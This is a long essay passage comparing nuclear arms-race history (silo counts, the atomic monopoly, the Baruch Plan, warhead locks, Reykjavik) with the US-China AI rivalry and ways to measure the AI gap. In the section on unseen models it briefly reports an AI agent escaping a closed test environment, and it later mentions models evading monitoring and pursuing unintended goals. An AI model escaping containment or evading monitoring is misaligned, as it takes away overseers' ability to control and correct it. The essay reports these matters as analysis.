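The new silos make an attack much harder. At the same 90 percent chance per warhead, sending two warheads to each of China's 18 missiles in 2006 would have given the United States an 83 percent chance of destroying them all. Against 300 silos, the same approach would take 600 warheads and have only a 5 percent chance. Three warheads per silo would raise the chance to 74 percent but use 900 warheads, more than half of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed. The attack would be this hard even if many of the silos were empty, as long as the attacker did not know which ones.

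It is less clear that fear of American primacy caused the buildup. Press predicted it well in advance and explained why China would react more than Russia, which counts in his favor. But the timing fits less well. Commercial satellite images revealed China's large new silo fields only in 2021, though silos are an old technology that China could have built much sooner. By 2021, China had grown richer and its relations with the United States were far worse. Chinese leaders may have wanted to make sure they could retaliate, to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan, or to have an arsenal that matched their country's standing. Any of these motives would lead them to build more missiles, and they have said little about their reasons.

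*Proceedings November 2023* (2023), a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization program, and presents this timing as evidence against American responsibility. The timing means that the current program did not start the buildup, but it doesn't rule out a response to the more accurate missiles and missile defenses that the United States had deployed by 2006, which Lieber and Press thought would provoke one.

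Russia reacted angrily but did not build a larger arsenal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II*, President Vladimir Putin promised more spending on weapons after the article appeared. Alexei Arbatov, who had also written in the *Foreign Affairs* exchange, called for Russia to build about 30 Topol-M missiles a year instead of eight. In 2007 Russian generals threatened to target planned American missile defenses in Poland and the Czech Republic and to leave a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Missile Defense*, 2007). Yet Russia had about 3,800 strategic warheads in 2006 and later accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia already relied on launch on warning during the Cold War, so fear of American primacy in 2006 cannot have created that reliance.

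Russia concentrated on new ways to deliver warheads. Payne, Foster and Geipel (2017) counted more than 20 Russian programs to build or modernize strategic nuclear systems, including a hypersonic glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle. Both could avoid defenses against ballistic missiles. American missile defense is a more likely cause of these weapons than the 2006 article, because Russian experts were already saying that America's 2001 decision to leave the ABM Treaty had made Moscow determined to penetrate any future defenses.

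Russia had far more warheads than existing American defenses could stop, so its leaders may have feared that the United States would use those defenses against the warheads left after an American first strike, or build a much larger shield later. Podvig suggested a less strategic explanation, that military and industrial organizations in both countries want to build weapons and use the other side's programs to justify them. In 2006, he doubted that either Russia or China really considered its deterrent inadequate.

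The United States has since given its rivals more reason to worry about its defenses. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defense for the whole country, later named Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in space. Earlier American defenses were officially meant to stop small arsenals such as North Korea's, but this one is also meant to stop attacks by Russia and China. Golden Dome came too late to have caused China's new silos or Russia's glide vehicle. If it works well, both countries will have a reason to build more weapons. They may build more even if it works badly, because they have to plan years ahead for a defense whose performance they cannot test.

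China's buildup also puts pressure on the United States. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press explained that American policy forbids deliberately targeting civilians, so the United States plans to retaliate against military targets, many of them hardened. Its forces must be able to destroy hundreds of these targets after absorbing an attack, and every new Chinese silo adds another. The easiest response would be to load one to two thousand reserve warheads onto existing missiles and bombers after New START expired, but Lieber and Press expected Russia and China to respond.

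They proposed that the United States threaten to strike an enemy's cities in response to an all-out attack on American cities. Perhaps 1,000 weapons would then be enough to guarantee that 100 survived to retaliate, and new Chinese silos would not add to the number of targets. They still wanted the United States to be able to disarm weaker opponents such as North Korea. For Russia and China, however, they now recommended something close to McNamara's assured destruction, though they had earlier announced the end of mutual assured destruction. With New START gone, no treaty prevents the United States from loading the extra warheads instead of adopting their proposal.

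## What did the United States do with its nuclear lead, and did it ever help its rival become more secure?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. During that time it could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation, so the period is the closest nuclear precedent for an AI lead that might be decisive. Yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, and it could not stop the Soviets from building a bomb.

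### A small stockpile

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) later declassified official figures for the early stockpile. They are lower than some other estimates, which put the 1949 total at about 200. The last column converts each year's stockpile into one-megaton warheads, the unit McNamara later used. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 25-kiloton bomb destroys about a twelfth as much area as a one-megaton warhead.

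| Year | Weapons | Total yield (megatons) | One-megaton warheads that would destroy the same area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 14 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 30 |

By this measure, the whole American stockpile of 1949 was equivalent to about 14 of the 400 warheads that McNamara later wanted for assured destruction. Most of the early bombs were not ready to use. At the start of 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled, and in 1948 only about thirty of its bombers could carry an atomic bomb.

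In May 1949 a military committee estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but not defeat the country, and might even unite the Soviet people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then approved a war plan, Offtackle, on that assumption. The planners expected Soviet armies to overrun Western Europe while the United States and its allies held Britain and North Africa, bombed the Soviet Union, and eventually fought their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that Soviet planners pictured the next war in much the same way, so neither side's military thought the bomb could win a world war by itself.

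### Pressure without threats

President Truman believed the bomb would help him deal with Stalin, but Holloway finds that Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. American diplomats hoped the Soviets would be more willing to compromise at a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, but the Soviets were more stubborn. Stalin thought any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure, and he called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness".

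Truman used the bomb most openly for leverage in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but these lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic weapons. The Soviets lifted the blockade the following May. The bombers may have made them more careful, but the airlift that had supplied the city for almost a year explains the outcome at least as well.

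The monopoly probably raised American confidence more than it strengthened the American bargaining position. Holloway argues that it made the United States more willing to promise to defend Western Europe, a promise it made in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. He also thinks it made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but less willing to compromise. A government can fear war and still refuse to give way in negotiations, especially if it doubts that the other side will start one.

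The American lead also gave Stalin a reason to end it. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed a decree that turned a small Soviet project into a crash program. Soviet scientists tested a bomb twenty months behind their government's schedule but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, so American leaders never knew how long their lead would last.

In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68* reviewed the American position for Truman. It judged that the United States could still deliver a powerful atomic blow, but admitted that the country was "not prepared to threaten the use" of its superiority to coerce the Soviets into agreements.

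### The case for striking first

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear arsenal. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea through the armed forces. Orvil Anderson, the Air Force general who ran the Air War College, argued that building a force intended to destroy the United States is an act of war, so destroying that force first is self-defense. In a classified 1948 memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy.

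A board led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. It recommended that the United States revise its traditional idea of aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the recommendation to Truman as a political decision and did not argue against it. Gentile counts this as support for preventive war. But the board was worried about surprise attack, and its wording would also cover a preemptive strike on an enemy about to attack, which is a less radical idea.

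The loudest calls for preventive war came a year after the monopoly ended, during the first summer of the Korean War. On August 25, 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech in Boston in which, according to *What Are We Waiting For?*, he praised the American revolutionaries as "aggressors for freedom". He said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Truman answered in a broadcast a week later, calling preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries" (Truman Library, 1950). When Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview at about the same time, the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

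Preventive war never became official policy, and Bernard Brodie later recalled that it had been a live issue only for "a very small but earnest minority".

### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is a large part of the reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, since the military did not expect even the 1949 stockpile to defeat it. But the shortage was partly a choice. The United States built only four weapons in 1947, compared with 264 in 1950, according to DOE figures. Reactor trouble slowed production, but a government determined to exploit its monopoly would probably have tried harder to build bombs before the monopoly ended. The United States also did not attack in 1952, when it had 841 weapons, though by then the Soviet Union had some of its own.

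Moral and political restraint also mattered. Truman's decisions are better evidence of this than his broadcast, since a president would hardly have announced a plan for surprise attack. He did not want to use the bomb again and never seriously considered it in Korea, even when Chinese troops were driving the Americans back. His NATO allies strongly opposed its use, and his officials worried about how Asians would react to a second use against Asians. The officials also had military reasons, since Korea offered few good targets. President Eisenhower was more willing to use nuclear weapons, and in March 1953 he complained that the "tabu" on them would have to be destroyed. He did not use them either, which suggests that the taboo constrained him even though he disliked it.

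Truman was much more reluctant to start a war than to plan for using the bomb in one. In September 1948 he endorsed a policy paper stating that the United States must be ready to use atomic weapons in a war.

The third explanation is that the Soviet army deterred an American attack even before the Soviet Union had a bomb. An attack would probably have led to the Soviet conquest of Western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect. NSC 68 considered war as an option and rejected it partly for this reason. It predicted that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet armies could still dominate most of Europe and Asia.

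The Soviet army could deter an American attack because American bombs were scarce. With a thousand bombs and enough bombers, the United States might have stopped that army before it reached the English Channel. The Joint Chiefs had no attractive plan for a preventive war because they had few bombs and faced the Soviet army, and Truman showed little interest in finding one because of political restraint. A state that falls behind in AI could likewise depend on a deterrent other than AI. China is better placed to do this than Stalin was, because it already has nuclear weapons.

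### The quarrel over who would disarm first

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public power official, released a report proposing that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. In June Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the United Nations with a revised version that added penalties for violators and barred members of the Security Council from vetoing those penalties.

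The Baruch Plan would have taken effect in stages. The international authority would first survey uranium deposits and set up its controls. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only when these controls were working. Five days after the United States presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would come afterward.

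Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then backed out, it would have kept them and learned where the Soviet mines and factories were. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were secretly building some.

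Splitting the plan into smaller steps would not have solved the problem, because the two sides' concessions were not equally reversible. The United States could have rebuilt its nine bombs, since its scientists knew how to make them, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back secrets it had revealed. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini in July, which made its offer look less sincere.

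The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. A better order of steps might not have won that consent, because Stalin's crash program was already under way and the veto and foreign inspections were also serious obstacles. But the disagreement over order at least gave each government a respectable reason to refuse.

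By 1950 American officials had become more demanding. The National Security Council paper warned that atomic disarmament alone would weaken the United States more than the Soviet Union, which could then attack Western Europe with its army while the Americans raced to rebuild their bombs. The paper called for an agreement on conventional forces at the same time. It also said that effective controls would require opening up the Soviet Union so far that its political system would have to start changing.

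### Accepting a secure rival

By the early 1960s the United States could no longer count on preventing Soviet retaliation, and McNamara began to see an advantage in that. In a *Saturday Evening Post* interview published in December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, he said that the balance might be more stable once both sides had a sure second-strike capability. He reasoned, much as Schelling had, that a government whose missiles can survive an attack has less need to fire them at the first warning.

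This was remarkable for an official whose country still had a large lead, but McNamara accepted greater Soviet security without helping to provide it. The Soviets designed and paid for their own silos and submarines, and the United States kept getting better at finding and destroying them. The ABM Treaty ten years later came closer to helping, because the United States gave up a nationwide defense that might have stopped a weakened Soviet retaliation, though it did so in exchange for the same limit on the Soviets.

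### Telling Moscow about warhead locks

The United States helped the Soviet Union more directly with preventing accidents. A permissive action link is an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, some of which were mounted on allied aircraft with few American guards. American officials then described the idea openly, partly so that the Soviets would adopt it, and John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave a public speech about it that December. A mutinous Soviet officer with an unlocked missile could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States stood to benefit from Soviet locks almost as much as from its own.

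The United States shared the principle behind its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union, but not the circuit designs. The Soviets later developed controls of their own, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced them.

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) uses American nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to examine why rivals sometimes share safety technology and sometimes fail to. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that sharing depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A country can convey a simple idea to a rival in a speech. More complex safety technology requires engineers from both countries to work together, and each side then risks revealing how its weapons are built. In the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help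 with warhead locks, partly because it feared revealing too much about its own warheads.

Ding's finding helps evaluate proposals for "permissive action links for AI". If the proposal is a rule requiring two officials to approve the release of a dangerous model, a rival could copy it from a public description. A lock built into the chips that run the model would be much harder to share, because a rival would want to examine the hardware before trusting it, and doing so could reveal how to make better chips or break the lock.

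A safety device can also make a rival's weapons more useful. Wohlstetter had warned that scattering weapons to protect them from attack would make accidents more likely. Locks reduce that danger, so a government with them can scatter its weapons and keep them on alert with less fear of losing control. In a nuclear balance this may be a benefit, because scattered weapons are harder to destroy in a first strike. It would be less welcome to the side in the lead if that side was counting on its rival to hold back for fear of accidents.

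### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses against ballistic missiles, including defenses based in space. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev feared that SDI would give the United States a first-strike advantage, because a shield might stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American attack.

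Reagan addressed this fear when he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate all their offensive ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of its defenses. He argued that without such missiles, neither side could combine a first strike with missile defenses. He said the United States was not seeking superiority and reminded Gorbachev that it had offered to put its atomic weapons under international control after the war, when it "could have dictated to the whole world". He did not mention that the offer required the Soviets to accept the controls first.

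Gorbachev said he could not take the sharing offer seriously because the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment or even milk factories. He said that giving away its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits, and Gorbachev replied that the president did not know what the project contained.

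He had good reasons for his disbelief apart from American trade policy. Reagan was offering to share a defense that nobody had built, and only "if these measures prove feasible". A later president could have refused to honor the promise. The Soviet Union would have had to let the research continue and start giving up its missiles before it received anything. As with the Baruch Plan, the country that was ahead was asking its rival to trust it during the transition.

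Soviet engineers would have learned from the shared designs how to get through the shield. That danger would have been smaller if both countries had given up their ballistic missiles, but the United States would have had to be sure that the Soviets had not hidden any.

Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to keep missile defense research in the laboratory. He told Reagan that SDI did not concern him militarily because the Soviet Union could answer it by other means. But the interpreter Pavel Palazhchenko remembered it as the most sensitive issue on the Soviet side, and how hard Gorbachev tried to restrict the program supports that recollection. The summit ended the next day without an agreement because Reagan would not accept the laboratory limit.

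### Three kinds of sharing

These cases involve three kinds of help, which carry very different risks for the country that is ahead.

| What the leader shares | Nuclear case | What the rival gains | Risk to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to prevent accidents | The idea of warhead locks | Better control over its own weapons | Small for a simple idea, larger if engineers must work together |
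| Ways to make a force survive | Mostly acceptance: McNamara's view in 1962 and the ABM Treaty | Confidence that it can retaliate | Loses the chance to disarm the rival |
| The capability itself | Reagan's offer to share missile defenses | The leader's own advantage | Loses the lead |

Most proposals for AI cooperation between rivals concern preventing accidents. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats safety research as separate from performance research, so that countries could share the first while limiting the second, and points out that companies already publish safety tools such as evaluations. The two sometimes overlap, though. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also warns that tests for whether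 a model can help someone make a biological weapon can leak sensitive security information to the other side.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of warhead locks to China. It recommends that American and Chinese experts start talking now, because such contacts made later nuclear cooperation possible. But it considers procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents a safer subject than technical work, which might help China build more capable AI. This fits Ding's finding, but if preventing an accident with a very capable system requires detailed technical knowledge, the advice leaves out the help that might matter most.

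Survivability is harder to define for AI. A leader might tell its rival about weaknesses in the rival's nuclear command system that an AI could exploit, or accept limits on using AI to hunt for submarines. Either step would make the rival safer without giving it better AI. It would also be a bigger sacrifice for the leader than the warhead locks were, because the leader would give up a possible way to win.

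An offer to share the capability, or the wealth and power it produced, would face the objection Gorbachev raised. If the United States promised to share the benefits of superintelligence, a Chinese leader could point out that it has restricted advanced AI chips since 2022.

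## How large is the AI gap between the United States and China, and can it be measured?

Public estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The American advantage in computing power looks much larger, while China leads in some kinds of deployment.

*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, a 2026 article from African Futures and Innovation, puts the gap at seven months, treats this as equivalent to a 2.7 percent difference in performance, and concludes that the two countries are close to parity. It argues that this is good because parity prevented nuclear war, even during the Cuban missile crisis. But the United States had a far larger arsenal than the Soviet Union in 1962, so the only parity then was in the ability to retaliate. The two AI figures compare the quality of models and don't measure whether either country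 could deter the other.

### Where the two figures come from

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have built every model at the frontier of this index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months over that period, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Two models from late 2025 show how uncertain the estimate is. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8.7-point difference corresponds to about seven and a half months of progress. But the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max, from 139.8 to 153.2, is 13.4 points wide, almost as much as the frontier rises in a year, and its upper end overlaps with the range for Gemini.

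Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

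This percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the votes would be the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. The scores work like chess ratings, and by the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's, so the gap between these two American companies was more than half as large as the gap between the countries.

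The Next Web contrasts the 2.7 percent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in benchmark scores, so comparing them with the 2.7 percent cannot show how much the gap has narrowed. Test scores also converge as models approach full marks. If one model answers 98 percent of questions correctly and another 96 percent, they look almost equal, though the second makes twice as many mistakes.

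Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way degrees Celsius do. Measuring the gap as a lag in months partly avoids this problem, because changing the scale does not change the date on which each country reached a given score. The lag still depends on which tests go into the score. The seven-month and 2.7 percent figures measure different things.

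### Newer estimates and what a lag might cost

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. The average difference in capability was 8 points, which would have meant a lag of nearly seven months at the earlier pace of 14 points a year. The most likely explanation is that progress sped up in 2026. If so, the lag in months can shrink while the difference in capability stays the same.

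In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 ranked third on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat the Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, on 12 of 35 benchmarks.

Estimates from the autumn differ on whether the gap is narrowing. The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap in October was around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This seems inconsistent with Stanford's 2.7 percent in March unless the two figures use different measures. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind,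 citing American export controls and a crackdown on copying.

A lag is easier to picture as a difference in cost. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the country behind pays what the leader paid for the same score when the lag began.

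| Lag | Cost of the same score, relative to the leader | AI agents it can run for the price of the leader's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4 times | about 430 |
| 7 months | 4.5 times | about 220 |
| 9 months | 6.8 times | about 150 |
| 14 months | 20 times | about 50 |

The real difference could be much smaller, because Chinese companies compete on low prices and may have found savings of their own. It could also be larger in effect, because a country whose models cannot yet produce a result cannot get that result from them by spending more.

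### Computing power and deployment

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into building a model. Epoch AI's estimates for July 2025 suggest that xAI, an American company, used about 100 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for a version of Qwen3. Yet Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the capabilities index, compared with 145.3 for the Qwen3 model. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of American model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with perhaps 14 times as much compute as the Qwen3 model. Epoch AI labels its figures for both American models speculative.

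Alibaba may have used its chips more efficiently, or it may have learned from American companies' discoveries. Either way, models with similar scores can be built with very different resources. Those resources still matter after training, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model and run each one for longer. Estimates for single models don't show how many chips each country has in total.

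China looks stronger than the United States on some measures of deployment. The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and accounts for 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents. Neither figure measures the practical effect of advanced AI well, because a factory robot may run on simple software and a patent may never become a product. But a country that uses slightly weaker models in many more factories and offices could gain more from AI than a rival with the best model.

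### Models that outsiders cannot see

Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

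Even invited inspectors can publish only part of what they learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examines how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

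Secrecy can make the public gap smaller or larger than the real one. If Chinese models appear seven months behind, but American laboratories hold new models back for five months and Chinese laboratories for one, the real lag is 11 months (7 + 5 − 1). If the Chinese laboratories wait five months and the American ones wait one, the real lag is three months (7 + 1 − 5), even though both governments could see the same rankings as in the first case.

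### Missile gaps and counting rules

American intelligence made a much larger mistake about Soviet missiles. After Sputnik in 1957, it predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories made missiles like sausages, and Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". Satellite photographs helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961. The true number was probably below ten, and the United States had several times as many. By then Kennedy had accelerated American missile programs, partly in response to Khrushchev's bluff.

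Companies and officials may be similarly tempted to misstate the AI gap. A company that wants government support may gain from warning that China is close behind, and a Chinese official may gain from announcing that the gap has nearly closed. Satellites can photograph data centers, as they once photographed launch sites, but the photographs do not show how good the models inside are.

Better intelligence did not end the arguments over nuclear numbers, because the two arsenals were built differently and each government could choose a measure by which it was behind. In 1972 the first SALT agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes), which satellites could count. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. American critics called this unequal, although the United States was fitting several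 warheads to many of its missiles and had more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. Soviet missiles were larger, which gave them the advantage in throw-weight that worried Paul Nitze.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 set equal ceilings on the combined number of launchers and bombers. Satellites could not see the warheads inside a missile's nose, so the negotiators agreed that if either country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but the rule was a sensible way to count something that could not be observed directly.

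A similar rule for AI would be harder to write. A missile tested with ten warheads does not later carry fifty, but a developer can make a model much more capable after a test by training it further, connecting it to other software or giving it more computing time.

The American and Soviet governments both knew that a few dozen warheads on their cities would be a catastrophe, whatever units they preferred for comparing arsenals. Nobody has identified a comparable threshold for AI capability. Two countries could be roughly equal in AI without either knowing it, and each could keep believing it was behind.

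### A limit based on perplexity

A proposal from OpenAI might supply a common unit, although its purpose is safety. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity. They call it pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

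Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use the measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures and acknowledges that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

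A lag measured in months can also mislead, because the pace of progress changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A competitor seven months behind would have trailed by 0.013 at the old pace and by 0.091, seven times as much, at the new one.

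Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on this one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practice tasks such as writing code and are rewarded for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Those scores are close to Epoch AI's, so perplexity would not have shown a difference more than twice as large as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

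A limit on loss could even stop the wrong model. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 and so would have been blocked first, but scored only 137. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of making models pursue unintended goals. He wants developers to track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

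His remaining objection is that developers could cheat by making a model's loss look worse while barely weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because it would slow development and companies could improve the rules over time.

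Comparing countries this way would be harder than comparing American companies. OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own code, and a Chinese competitor given that sample might train on it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading companies. But the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust that third party and let it test unreleased models. Either government might also have reason to cheat. A state trying to deter its rival may want to look stronger than it is, as Khrushchev did, while a state facing a limit on capability has reason to look weaker.

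### Copying, theft and imitation

A country can also close a gap in AI by stealing the leader's work. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists followed it closely for their first test. They still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium, which took years. A trained AI model is a file, so a thief with suitable chips can start using a copy almost at once.

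Imitation is slower than theft but does not require a break-in. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to give it some of the stronger model's abilities. Developers can also learn from published research, hire a competitor's staff or start from an open-weight model. Larsen and colleagues warn that a limit on perplexity could give rivals more to steal. Companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using, and a rival outside the agreement could steal those methods and use them immediately.

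Copying has not eliminated the gap so far. A stolen model comes without the chips to run it widely. A country with far fewer chips than the leader might match the leader's best model on a test but be unable to run nearly as many copies. A stolen model also starts to go out of date as soon as the leader improves its own, and how much that matters depends partly on whether the leader's gains compound.

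Theft also makes any measurement of the gap a less reliable guide to the future. A missile silo took months to dig, which gave analysts time to spot it in satellite images. A country nine months behind in AI could catch up with the leader's best model in a day by stealing it, and the victim might not find out.

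## Can a lead in AI become decisive?

Some people think a lead of only seven or nine months in AI could change the balance of power, because they expect AI to take over much of the work of improving AI. If it does, the country in front might keep pulling further ahead. Critics expect the follower to catch up, as followers did in most past technologies.

### The case for a lead

Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a test that is easier to apply. An actor has a decisive advantage if it could, and plausibly would, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it kept advancing. It would not have to conquer or govern anyone. The American atomic monopoly did not meet this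 test, because the United States had too few bombs to be sure of stopping the Soviet program and Truman did not want to start a war.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the idea to a much wider audience with his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage", and he expected the American and Chinese governments to race for it once they understood this.

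On this view, a lead of months could decide a war, because AI might compress years of research into months. Suppose China is six months behind the United States, and each country's progress becomes ten times faster once its AI can do the research. The United States reaches that point first and makes five years' worth of ordinary progress in the six months before China does. China then speeds up too but stays six months behind, so the technological gap remains that large. Armies have often fought well with equipment five years older than the enemy's, but with a hundredfold speedup, a six-month lead would amount to 50 years of ordinary progress, which few armies could overcome.

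In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies should lead in AI. Mateusz recounts that Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and to share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition's strategy.

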